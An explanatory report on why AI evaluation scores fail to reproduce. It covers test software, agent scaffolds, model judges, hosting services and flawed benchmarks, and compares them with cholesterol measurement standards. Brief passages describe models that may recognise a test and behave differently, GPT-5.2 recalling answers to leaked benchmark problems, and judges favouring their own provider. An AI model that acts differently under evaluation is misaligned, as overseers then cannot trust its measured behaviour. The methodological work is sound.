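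Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the test software. Three programs were in use, and their prompts differed only in details such as an added "Question:" or a missing subject line. They differed much more in what they counted as the model's answer:

- The original program, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model would really have written something else.
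- Stanford's program, HELM, required the model to produce the correct letter itself.
- EleutherAI's program, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each with its letter and full text.

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
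| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

EleutherAI's program scored LLaMA-65B about 15 points lower than the other two programs did, but GPT-NeoX-20B 7 points higher. It also ranked Falcon-40B first, while the others ranked it third. The offset between CDC's cholesterol method and mass spectrometry was steady enough to correct with a single factor, but no single factor would convert these AI scores.

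Hugging Face did not say which program was right. The original method might score weak models too highly, because it rules out every response except the four letters. Volunteers nonetheless rewrote EleutherAI's program to match the original's numbers, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard. MMLU scores from different sources were still hard to compare, so Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced another ranking, with standard prompts and every raw answer published.

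### Prompts and test packages

National AI institutes had the same problem when they first tested a model together. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore got 89.9 percent, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. When the teams shared their code and read the outputs together, they found that their programs picked out the model's final answer differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

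On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the institutes' scores were 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. The institutes had prompted the model differently, and there was no bug to fix. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The benchmark does not specify how much help a model should get, so each score is a fair measure of something slightly different.

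Test packages still disagreed in 2026. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, through three widely used packages with nominally the same settings and 300 questions per benchmark. The scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, and 22.7 on BBQ, which tests for social bias. The cause was much like the one in 2023. Each package scored something different; for example, one used the probabilities of full answers and another used the probabilities of answer letters.

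Li and colleagues also ran three models under 48 combinations of prompt, randomness, worked examples and scoring rule. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared. Five of the six still appeared when they used only settings found in existing benchmarks or packages. A tester who wanted a particular model to win could therefore have picked established settings that produced that result. All three models were small and ran in a compressed form, and results for larger models may vary less.

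Berriche and colleagues ran a broader study, testing ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. In the worst cases, the testing itself broke down. One benchmark's software cut off each model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its output ended before it reached an answer. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before scoring, raised its score by 85.9 points.

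The choice of program for extracting answers changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3 points. A tester who reads a few outputs will notice a model that has answered nothing, but an error of one or two points is harder to spot and can still reorder models with close scores. When Berriche and colleagues applied one standard set of rules, nine of the ten models moved by three places or more on at least one benchmark.

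Some tests are fairly robust to changes in setup. When Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, but the differences were not statistically significant. The test has only 198 questions, so a score near 77 percent has a standard error of about 3 points.

### Agent tools

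An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. A scaffold is the software that gives the agent those tools and manages the steps. Because the scaffold does part of the work, it can greatly affect the score.

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which agents must try to repair 500 real faults in open-source programs. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which gives those figures, also cites swings of nearly 48 points for a single model on another leaderboard.

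Whether this counts as error depends on what the score is for. A customer choosing a coding product needs a score for the model and scaffold together. Someone comparing two models needs the same scaffold for both. A published score that names only the model serves neither purpose well.

Even a single tester's scores can stop being comparable when it changes its test setup. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environment and limits on text length, and scores improved significantly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records the change as version 2.0.0. Epoch AI retested key models and removed older results from its default graph, which prevented readers from mistaking the effect of the new software for progress in the models.

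A third joint exercise by the national institutes, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives some counter-evidence. It tested two open models on two sets of hacking problems. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, and doubling the text limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens hardly helped. Only temperature mattered, and only for the model labelled E. (UK AISI's web summary, *International joint testing exercise*, names model F instead, but the full report's figures point to E.) These were single changes within one scaffold, whereas the large differences above came from replacing the whole scaffold. The two models also solved very little of the harder set, so a setting had less room to lower their scores.

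### Models acting as judges

A program can check an answer that is a letter or a number, but many tasks have no single correct answer. Paying people to grade thousands of responses is slow and expensive, so testers often use a model as the judge.

The other half of the same joint exercise compared model judges with human annotators. Agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were requests for help with fraud, and others involved private information that the agents should protect. Two judge models and the annotators then decided whether each agent had behaved safely. The larger judge disagreed with the annotators on about 23 percent of tasks on average, with a range of 15 to 36 percent across languages. The smaller one disagreed on about 28 percent, with a range of 23 to 41 percent.

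The judges made some simple mistakes. In one task, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Agents sometimes began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People marked this as a failure, but some judges marked it as a pass. One judge recorded an "outright refusal" after noting that the agent had started the task.

The judge's bias can't be calculated from its disagreement rate alone. Suppose that people pass 46 percent of an agent's tasks and the judge disagrees on 23 percent. If every disagreement is a pass that people would have failed, the judge's pass rate is 69 percent. If half are wrong passes and half are wrong failures, its pass rate is 46 percent, the same as people's, even though it misjudged 23 percent of the tasks. Seah and colleagues found that the judges were usually too lenient, so the errors did not cancel. But both judges were stricter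 than people in Mandarin Chinese, so a correction worked out in one language could make the scores in another less accurate.

The human annotators also sometimes disagreed about the same record, and some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to assess. Part of the 23 percent therefore comes from differences among the annotators.

Judges also differ between benchmarks, and even within one. *JudgeArena* (2026) lists GPT-4.1 as the default judge in the code of Arena-Hard v2.0, while the benchmark's official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5. Anyone who runs the code unchanged therefore uses a different judge from the leaderboard.

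Companies also retire old models, including ones that benchmarks use as judges. *CARE-MH* (2026) rescored the same stored answers from MentalChat16K, a benchmark for mental health advice, after replacing its retired judges with newer models from the same two families, GPT and Gemini. The newer judges gave lower scores on nearly every measure. Like CDC's frozen serum, the stored answers had not changed, so the shift had to come from the judges. A developer who compared this year's model under the new judge with last year's published score would have seen an apparent decline caused by the change of judge. But CounselBench, another benchmark in the study, reproduced well with different judges.

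Some of the variation is random. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 identically configured runs of LiveMCPBench, which has 95 tasks for agents that use tools. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a mean of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. That is a CV of nearly 8 percent, compared with the 3 percent that the national program allowed a cholesterol laboratory. A tester would need about 29 runs to reduce the standard error of the mean to one point.

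Both the agent and the judge contributed to this scatter. In each run, the judge model writes a new list of key points for each task before grading, so two runs can grade the same task by different criteria. Regrading one stored set of answers many times would have shown how much of the scatter came from the judge.

### One model served by several companies

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, and any company can then run the model and sell access to it. Companies run the same weights with different software. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) lists ways that software can change a score, including how it splits text into tokens, picks the next token and formats a conversation before passing it to the model.

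Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, four times each, and found that every model's scores differed between hosts. It calls the host the largest source of variation in results, especially for open models. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and others allowed less text than they advertised. In one case the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so it performed the same on "low", "medium" and "high". Hosts did worse with a newly released model than with an established one, which is a problem because people most want scores for new models. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally avoids, so the gaps are wider than in its published scores.

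The most detailed figures come from a developer. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the responses with those of its own service. The requests tested tool calls, in which the model asks for a search or a program to run. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for November 2025, and these are some of those for Kimi K2 Thinking:

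| Service | Tool calls made | Agreement with Moonshot on when to call | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,958 | (reference) | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 73% or more | 100% |
| Google Vertex | 1,945 | 73% or more | 85.8% |
| Together | 1,893 | 73% or more | 84.6% |
| NovitaAI | 1,778 | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 68.1% | 83.1% |

About one call in seven through Google Vertex was malformed, so an agent that makes dozens of calls in a task would run into this repeatedly. Another Kimi model, K2 0905, made only half as many calls through Nebius as through Moonshot.

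At least some of the trouble lay in the model's release rather than with the hosts. An engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular free program for serving models, also failed at first to match Moonshot's results. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises users to download copies of the model with an updated chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into a single text. The template comes with the model, so a host that used the old files could have followed the instructions exactly and still got wrong results, as a laboratory could with a badly labelled calibrator.

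### Existing checks against a reference

Moonshot's verifier already works somewhat like a certification program. It has a reference (the company's own service), a shared set of samples and a pass limit. The limit applies to the agreement score:

agreement = 2 × calls made by both ÷ (host's calls + Moonshot's calls)

Model output is partly random, so even repeated runs on Moonshot's own service do not fully agree. For K2 Thinking, the service averaged 76 percent, with a low of 75.8, and Moonshot set the limit at 73. For K2 0905, the average was 84, the low was 82.7 and the limit was 80. Moonshot thus allowed for the reference's own variation and set each limit about 3 points below the lowest run, without deriving the size of that margin.

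The score is not very sensitive to excessive tool calling. A host that called a tool on all 4,000 requests would still reach about 66 percent, only 10 points below Moonshot's agreement with itself. Chutes came close to calling a tool on every request. The limit also doesn't cover format, so Google Vertex and Together could pass.

In 2026 Moonshot AI replaced the tool with a broader one. Its announcement, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, describes six checks, including image reading, long mathematical reasoning and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts new models before release so they can find faults before customers do. The announcement lists the official service's scores, such as 98.4 percent on a mathematics test, but does not state how far a host's score may differ from them. Moonshot also competes with the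 hosts it grades by selling access to its models, whereas CDC did not sell cholesterol tests.

MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware run by the industry group MLCommons, uses a reference implementation in the strict sense. A company can make a model run faster by storing its numbers less precisely, but the answers may get worse. In the tests with Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons therefore requires entries in the main division to keep at least 99 percent of the accuracy of a reference version that uses 16-bit numbers. If the reference scores 40 on a summarizing task, an entry needs at least 39.6. In *Text Summarization using LLAMA3_1-405b*, MLCommons tells companies to use the reference version, which is not meant to be fast, as an example of the rules and to measure speed with their own software. The division of labour between Abell–Kendall and the enzymatic tests is quite similar. Kanter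 explained in a 2021 talk that in tests of training speed, entries in the main division must be mathematically equivalent to the reference model, while an open division allows other designs.

Epoch AI tests whether the GPQA score a company reports differs from its own result for the same model at the 5 percent significance level. Its results have a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so a company's figure can be 4 to 6 points off and still pass. The limit gets stricter as Epoch AI does more runs. CDC had avoided this in its own significance test by assuming the same CV for every system.

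| Check | Reference | Pass limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's first verifier | Moonshot's own service | 73% or 80% agreement, just below the service's agreement with itself |
| MLPerf, Llama 3.1 405B | 16-bit reference version | 99% of the reference's accuracy |
| Epoch AI on GPQA claims | Epoch AI's own runs | No significant difference at the 5% level |

### Tests that rejected correct answers

These checks can show that a score differs from the reference, but not that the reference is right. In SWE-bench Verified, the scoring itself was flawed. Each task comes from a bug that programmers had already fixed, and the evaluator is a set of small test programs, many written for that particular fix. The agent gets the point if its version passes them all.

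In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up selection of problems from an older benchmark. Three experts had examined each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes how the company re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4 percent).

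In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests depended on a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In 26 problems, the tests were too wide. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmers had fixed three at once and the tests covered all three. The other seven had miscellaneous defects.

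The 59.4 percent applies only to problems chosen because a strong model struggled with them. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent. If no model could fairly solve those 82 and every other problem was sound, the highest fair score would be 83.6 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

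Like a laboratory's bias, this error does not show up in repeated runs, because a narrow test rejects the same correct repair every time. Finding the flaws took several hundred separate expert reviews.

A second fault pushed scores the other way. The problems and their solutions are public, and some were in the models' training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the wording of the task for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for the finished software. A model could gain points by recalling what an unfair test required. The two errors partly offset each other in the total, but they favoured the models trained on the most answers.

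Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5's score varied by almost 10 points depending on the scaffold.

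## Which parts of the cholesterol system can anchor AI evaluators

AI evaluators have few of the links that tie cholesterol tests to one reference. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current ways of measuring AI risk as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision. A review of safety benchmarks, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), found few that attempted traceable calibration. AI testers could still copy much of the cholesterol system. The main difficulty is the reference itself, because AI testers often have only a word such as "helpful" where chemists had a substance they could weigh.

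### The chain, link by link

Some writers on AI already borrow from measurement science. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a position paper from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, proposes applying traceability to AI, from a primary standard down to the point of use. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) treats reference cases as calibration standards, periodic retesting as recalibration, and monitoring in use as drift detection.

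Both works treat the AI system itself as the instrument. An AI evaluator fits that role better because, like a field method, it exists to measure something else. The last column of the table lists a published comparison where one exists, and "inference" marks a comparison based only on the cholesterol history.

| Link | For cholesterol | For an AI evaluator | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Cholesterol in serum | Share of answers that meet a written definition of "good" | Inference |
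| Best available judgment | Isotope dilution at NIST | A result that a machine can check or, failing that, a large expert panel | Inference |
| Slow reference procedure | Abell–Kendall | Trained experts who grade by fixed rules | *From Black-Box Confidence*, for the reference cases |
| Laboratories that reproduce it | The network | Separate groups of experts who grade the same unseen answers | Inference |
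| Fresh samples | Blood from at least 40 people | New answers from the models under test | Inference |
| Certification of the widely used tool | Instrument, reagent lot and calibrator lot | Judge model, prompt and scoring rule | Inference |
| Monitoring | Control serum, weekly results | Stored answers with fixed expert grades, rescored regularly | *From Black-Box Confidence* |
| Expiry | Two years | When the judge, its prompt or the tested models change | *From Black-Box Confidence*, for regular retesting |

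*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a working version of the reference procedure. Experts agree on written standards and use them to grade a set of examples, called the gold set. Engineers then adjust an AI judge to match those grades, and a person reads a record of the judge's work after every change. The standards stay fixed while the judge changes, much as manufacturers corrected their calibrators without changing the Abell–Kendall method. The engineers stop when agreement no longer improves, or when the judge agrees with the experts about as closely as the experts agree with each other.

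If engineers keep adjusting a judge on one gold set, it may fit the quirks of those examples. In July 2026, the international network of AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance tells evaluators to report final results only on items they have not used for tuning, typically 20 to 30 percent of the total. CDC took a similar risk when it let companies that had failed certification remeasure samples whose values they already knew.

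The institutes' joint tests are the closest equivalent to a laboratory network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined who designed and ran the three exercises, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and found no published exercise after those. The United States did not take part in the third. Three exercises in eight months can reveal disagreement between institutes, but they are too infrequent to keep the institutes in agreement the way the cholesterol network's monthly checks can for laboratories.

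The case for certifying widely used tools is as strong for AI judges as it was for cholesterol tests. A survey cited in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that 92 percent of teams run model judges as part of their routine software checks. These teams could not each assemble an expert panel, but one panel could test a popular judge for all of them. The certificate would have to name the exact model version, prompt and scoring rule.

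For monitoring, *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a close equivalent of a control serum. Before monitoring begins, the tester sets aside a fixed set of human-graded answers. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one of these "anchors", chosen at random. If a system's scores fall while the anchor scores hold steady, the system has probably changed. If the anchor scores move, the judge has changed, because the anchors themselves are fixed.

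### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A judge that gives only a pass or a fail can be wrong in two ways, by rejecting good answers or by accepting bad ones. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for both errors in 1978, for tests that screen people for disease, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges:

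corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 62 percent of Model A's answers. Experts grade a fresh sample of those answers, and the comparison shows that the judge accepts 90 percent of the good ones and rejects 80 percent of the bad ones. The corrected rate is:

(0.62 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 ÷ 0.70 = 60 percent

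The judge also passes 62 percent of Model B's answers, but it rejects only 70 percent of the bad ones, perhaps because Model B's mistakes are better written. These invented figures give the following result for 100 answers from each model:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 60 | 53 |
| Good answers the judge accepts | 54 | 48 |
| Bad answers the judge accepts | 8 | 14 |
| Judge's pass rate | 62% | 62% |
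| Corrected pass rate | 60% | 53% |

A tester who worked out the correction on Model A and reused it for Model B would report a tie at 60 percent. Reusing old test items can lead to the same mistake. Their expert grades may be sound, but the answers came from earlier models, and the judge's error rates may be different for a new model's answers. In laboratory medicine terms, the old answers may not be commutable. Checking whether they are requires fresh answers from the new model.

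Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. He had two judges grade answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. For each judge he calculated Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which is the denominator of the correction formula. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when grading Qwen's answers but only 0.09 when grading Gemma's.

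| Gemma's lead over Qwen, judged by Mistral Large | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| One correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Separate expert labels for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology the shared correction made a wrong answer much worse, and its 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. The tester could at least have taken the difference in J as a warning. In mathematics the tester would have had no clear warning, because J was moderate for both models and the difference could have been due to chance. The shared correction still turned a near tie into a loss for Gemma. Two models and two subjects can't show how common such failures are, but they are enough to rule out sharing a correction by default.

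The last row of the table uses a different method, a version of prediction-powered inference, which NAAIMES also suggests. It starts from the experts' average and adjusts it using the judge's results. Suppose experts pass 58 of 100 answers from Model A, while the judge passes 60 of the same 100 and 62 percent of a much larger set. The judge's pass rate is 2 points higher on the larger set, so the estimate rises by part of that gap. With a judge as good as the one above, the weight on the gap is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 59.4 percent. With a useless judge, the weight falls to zero and the estimate is just the experts' average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this method also makes better use of the same labels than the older formula.

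Either way, somebody has to pay experts to grade answers. If they grade 100 good and 100 bad answers from Model A, the measured sensitivity and specificity have standard errors of 3 and 4 points. These errors alone give the corrected 60 percent a standard error of about 3.4 points, and reducing that to one point would take about 2,400 graded answers. With 200 graded answers for each model, the tester could not be confident that the 7-point gap between A and B was real.

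Correcting a judge's results using very few reference labels can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct a judge that checked whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study's labelling form also showed people the judge's verdict, which could have biased their labels towards it. Reference graders should not see the verdicts that their labels will be used to check.

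### Cholesterol is one molecule

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) objects to treating AI tests as measuring instruments because "helpfulness" and "safety" are not substances. Unlike rulers or scales, it argues, benchmarks measure abstract concepts "for which no definite metric exists." *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a middle position. Physical measurement science may suit computer hardware, while a model's behaviour may have more in common with what psychologists test.

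The cholesterol history partly supports the sceptics. Certification worked less well for LDL, which is defined partly by convention, than for total cholesterol, and "helpfulness" is much less like a substance that can be weighed than LDL is. Still, laboratories were able to define LDL by a procedure and use that procedure to find where the direct tests failed.

Traceability can also apply to properties that are categories, such as pass or fail. The main international guides on measurement barely cover such properties, according to *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025). But clinical chemists helped publish a vocabulary for them in 2017, and an ISO standard discusses traceability for reference materials that have them.

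The best reply to the sceptics is to measure something narrower. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) separates a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, which is an abstract idea. Accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions is a criterion, and "mathematical reasoning" is a construct. A reference chain can anchor the criterion. The sceptics are right about a single score for helpfulness, because two careful groups of experts could define helpfulness differently without either being wrong.

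A good chain also guarantees only that scores agree with the reference. Showing that a score is valid, meaning that it reflects what people want to know, requires separate evidence. Heart studies supplied that evidence for cholesterol, but AI testers have much less of it. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a policy article, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance. Only 38 percent of the safety benchmarks in the review explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

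The closest equivalent to a heart study would follow AI systems after their tests. It could check, for example, whether customers of a customer service agent that experts rate highly are less likely to call back about the same problem. A judge could agree perfectly with the experts and still give scores that don't predict repeat calls.

### When experts disagree

Abell–Kendall was a usable reference because trained laboratories got nearly the same results with it. Experts who grade AI answers often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three clinicians rated AI responses on mental health. Their agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores are almost unrelated. The correlation was below 0.40 on every measure, a level usually called "poor". It was lowest, at 0.087, for boundaries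 and ethical disclaimers.

Repeated runs of a model judge can agree much more closely than different experts do, without the model being more accurate. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) examined ratings of simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. Repeated runs had a correlation of 0.85 for GPT-5.5 and 0.94 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with only 0.20 between individual experts. Close agreement between runs shows that a model's scores have low imprecision, but their bias could still be large.

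Averaging over more experts helps when their differences are random. The counselling study reports a reliability of 0.79 for a 15-expert average, but only eight to ten experts rated each session, and the standard formula gives about 0.7 for that many. By the same formula, about 42 clinicians would be needed to reach 0.8 for the disclaimers in the mental health study.

Grades from forty clinicians would be expensive, and their average might not mean much. The mental health study found that the clinicians disagreed because they held different principles about what an AI system should do, and that they disagreed most on the highest-stakes items. If half a panel thinks a chatbot should refer a distressed user elsewhere and half thinks it should keep talking, an average grade represents neither view. Someone has to choose a rule first or publish a separate score for each view. There is no precedent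 for that choice in chemistry, but the education program's panel made a similar one when it picked 240 as a cutpoint on a smooth curve of risk.

Human standards also drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes in which people compared answers from two models and could say that both were bad. For 18 models that had not changed, the share of "both bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. Tracked separately, 17 of the 18 would have appeared to be getting worse. Subtracting the trend in other unchanged models reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Like CDC's frozen serum pools, unchanged models can show that a scale has shifted, but not where it should be set.

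### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

Published questions and answers end up in training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. A cholesterol instrument cannot memorise a blood sample, but CDC's protocol still called for new specimens. AI testers can likewise keep their questions private and replace them regularly. In July 2026 NIST announced a program that keeps its questions private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it tests models on hidden data with common scoring, beginning with models that handle images and text in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, also reported that the data would be exclusive to the program.

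Once a tester sends a hidden question to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could in principle keep a copy. Hidden questions therefore need an expiry date as much as judges do.

A reference chain helps less when a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. NAAIMES warns that cues in a question can cause this, and that a model may have noticed a test even if nothing it writes suggests so. Even if the judge graded every answer correctly, the score would still misrepresent the model in ordinary use. CDC could compare its network's monthly check results with controls from ordinary runs. The AI equivalent would be to grade a sample of real conversations, with the users' permission, and see whether the pass rate matches the test's. That comparison might reveal a difference but would not explain it, and it is impractical for dangerous requests that ordinary users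 seldom make.

### Errors in the reference, and judges that disappear

A shared reference passes its errors on to everyone who uses it. Certified cholesterol tests inherited the offset in CDC's method, but that offset was small, known and fairly steady.

An AI judge used as the reference can have a less regular bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models graded answers to medical questions, including their own. GPT-5.5 approved 86 percent of its own 50 answers, while Gemini 3.5 Flash approved 64 percent of the same answers. GPT-5.5's general leniency explained part of the gap, but judges still favoured models from their own provider after the study adjusted for leniency. A developer that calibrated its tests to a judge from its own company could therefore get a flattering result without intending to.

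Using many AI judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent votes. An average correlation of about 0.4 between their errors would be enough to produce this result. Adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. The cholesterol network had good reason to use CDC's value as its target rather than the group average.

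Members of a human panel can also share a bias, so the reference needs an occasional independent check. For computer code, this could be a fuller set of tests, and for medical advice, what happened to patients. Without such a check, a shared reference still makes scores comparable, but its users cannot know how far off the scores all are.

Judge models also become unavailable when companies replace them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared adjacent versions of the same judges and found that, in one case, Mistral 3.2, a check of overall accuracy would have missed the change. It also questioned tools that assume a two-number formula can convert an old judge's scores into a new one's.

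This objection is the easiest to answer, provided the reference is a set of expert grades and not a judge. Cholesterol instruments changed, but Abell–Kendall remained the reference method. Fiedler points out that a tester can run a new judge on answers experts have already graded and measure its error rates without new labels. This works only if the tester has kept the answers and they still resemble what current models write. A judge with published weights is safer still, because anyone can keep a copy.

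### What the standards bodies have produced

Official work on AI measurement grew quickly in 2026, but most of it is general guidance. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft and acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". NIST lists validity first among its open questions about AI measurement. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft, on measuring uplift, or how much a system improves what people can do.

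NAAIMES's guidance comes closest to a reference chain. It tells evaluators to check a judge against human judgments on a representative sample, look for bias in the grader, and label each version of a test. It also warns that automatic scoring tempts testers to measure whatever a machine can score easily. However, it doesn't limit how far a judge may differ from people or say whose grades should count as the reference. Cholesterol laboratories had a numerical target from the education program's panel and a reference from CDC to measure themselves against. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will turn next to agents.

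Another NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), helps organisations build their own evaluations in place of "one-size-fits-all tests," which is almost the opposite of a single reference method. This suits a hospital or bank with particular needs, and it need not conflict with a reference chain, because two organisations can ask different questions and still use a judge that the same experts have checked. But if each also defines "correct" in its own way, their scores will not be comparable.

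In Britain, NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* announced a launch event on 10 November 2026 for a centre that will work on defining what AI tests measure and how uncertain the results are. NPL is well placed to maintain a standard because it sells no AI models. In its position paper, though, NPL says that national measurement institutes work slowly and have far fewer staff than technology companies, that most lack expertise in AI's social effects, and that the continuing certification of AI algorithms is probably outside their remit. CDC ran both the reference method and the certification program for cholesterol, but AI may need a separate organisation for each, and nobody has yet taken on certification.

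### Tasks that are ready now

A scoring task suits a reference chain if experts can agree on the right grade, the judge can tell good answers from bad ones, and someone will pay for fresh labels. We can use evidence from 2026 to sort some common tasks by these criteria.

| Scoring task | Possible reference | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out a letter or number from an answer | A reference implementation, with people reading a sample | Yes |
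| Whether an agent took an action too early | Expert labels on recorded episodes | Probably |
| Narrow aspects of customer service calls | Expert ratings, separately for each aspect and industry | Yes, where raters agree |
| Whether an agent followed a company's policy | Expert labels on recorded episodes | No, the evaluators are too weak |
| Safety of mental health advice | None until experts agree on a rule | No |
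| General helpfulness | None | No |

Answer extraction is the easiest place to start because people rarely dispute which letter a model chose. The scoring program can run on stored outputs that people have already read, and any difference between its reading and theirs is an error in the program or an unclear rule. Differences of this kind caused much of the disagreement over MMLU scores.

For customer service, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* found that the ratio of human to judge scores was stable for most measures, so a simple correction could convert between them. In retail, the correlation between human and judge scores was above 0.9 for both judges tested. Corrections were unreliable on measures where the human raters disagreed, and the judges differed most from people on safety. The study therefore recommends calibrating separately for each measure and industry,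 with human review for safety.

How well an evaluator of AI agents performs depends heavily on the exact question. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic evaluators with human labels on 2,160 recorded episodes. One evaluator, a set of fixed rules that used no model, found all 11 cases in which an agent had committed to an action too early. With so few cases, a method that catches only three-quarters of them on average would still have about a one in 20 chance of catching all 11. But the rules take little computing power and give the same result every time, and no model judge was significantly better at identifying these early commitments or determining whether the task was done correctly.

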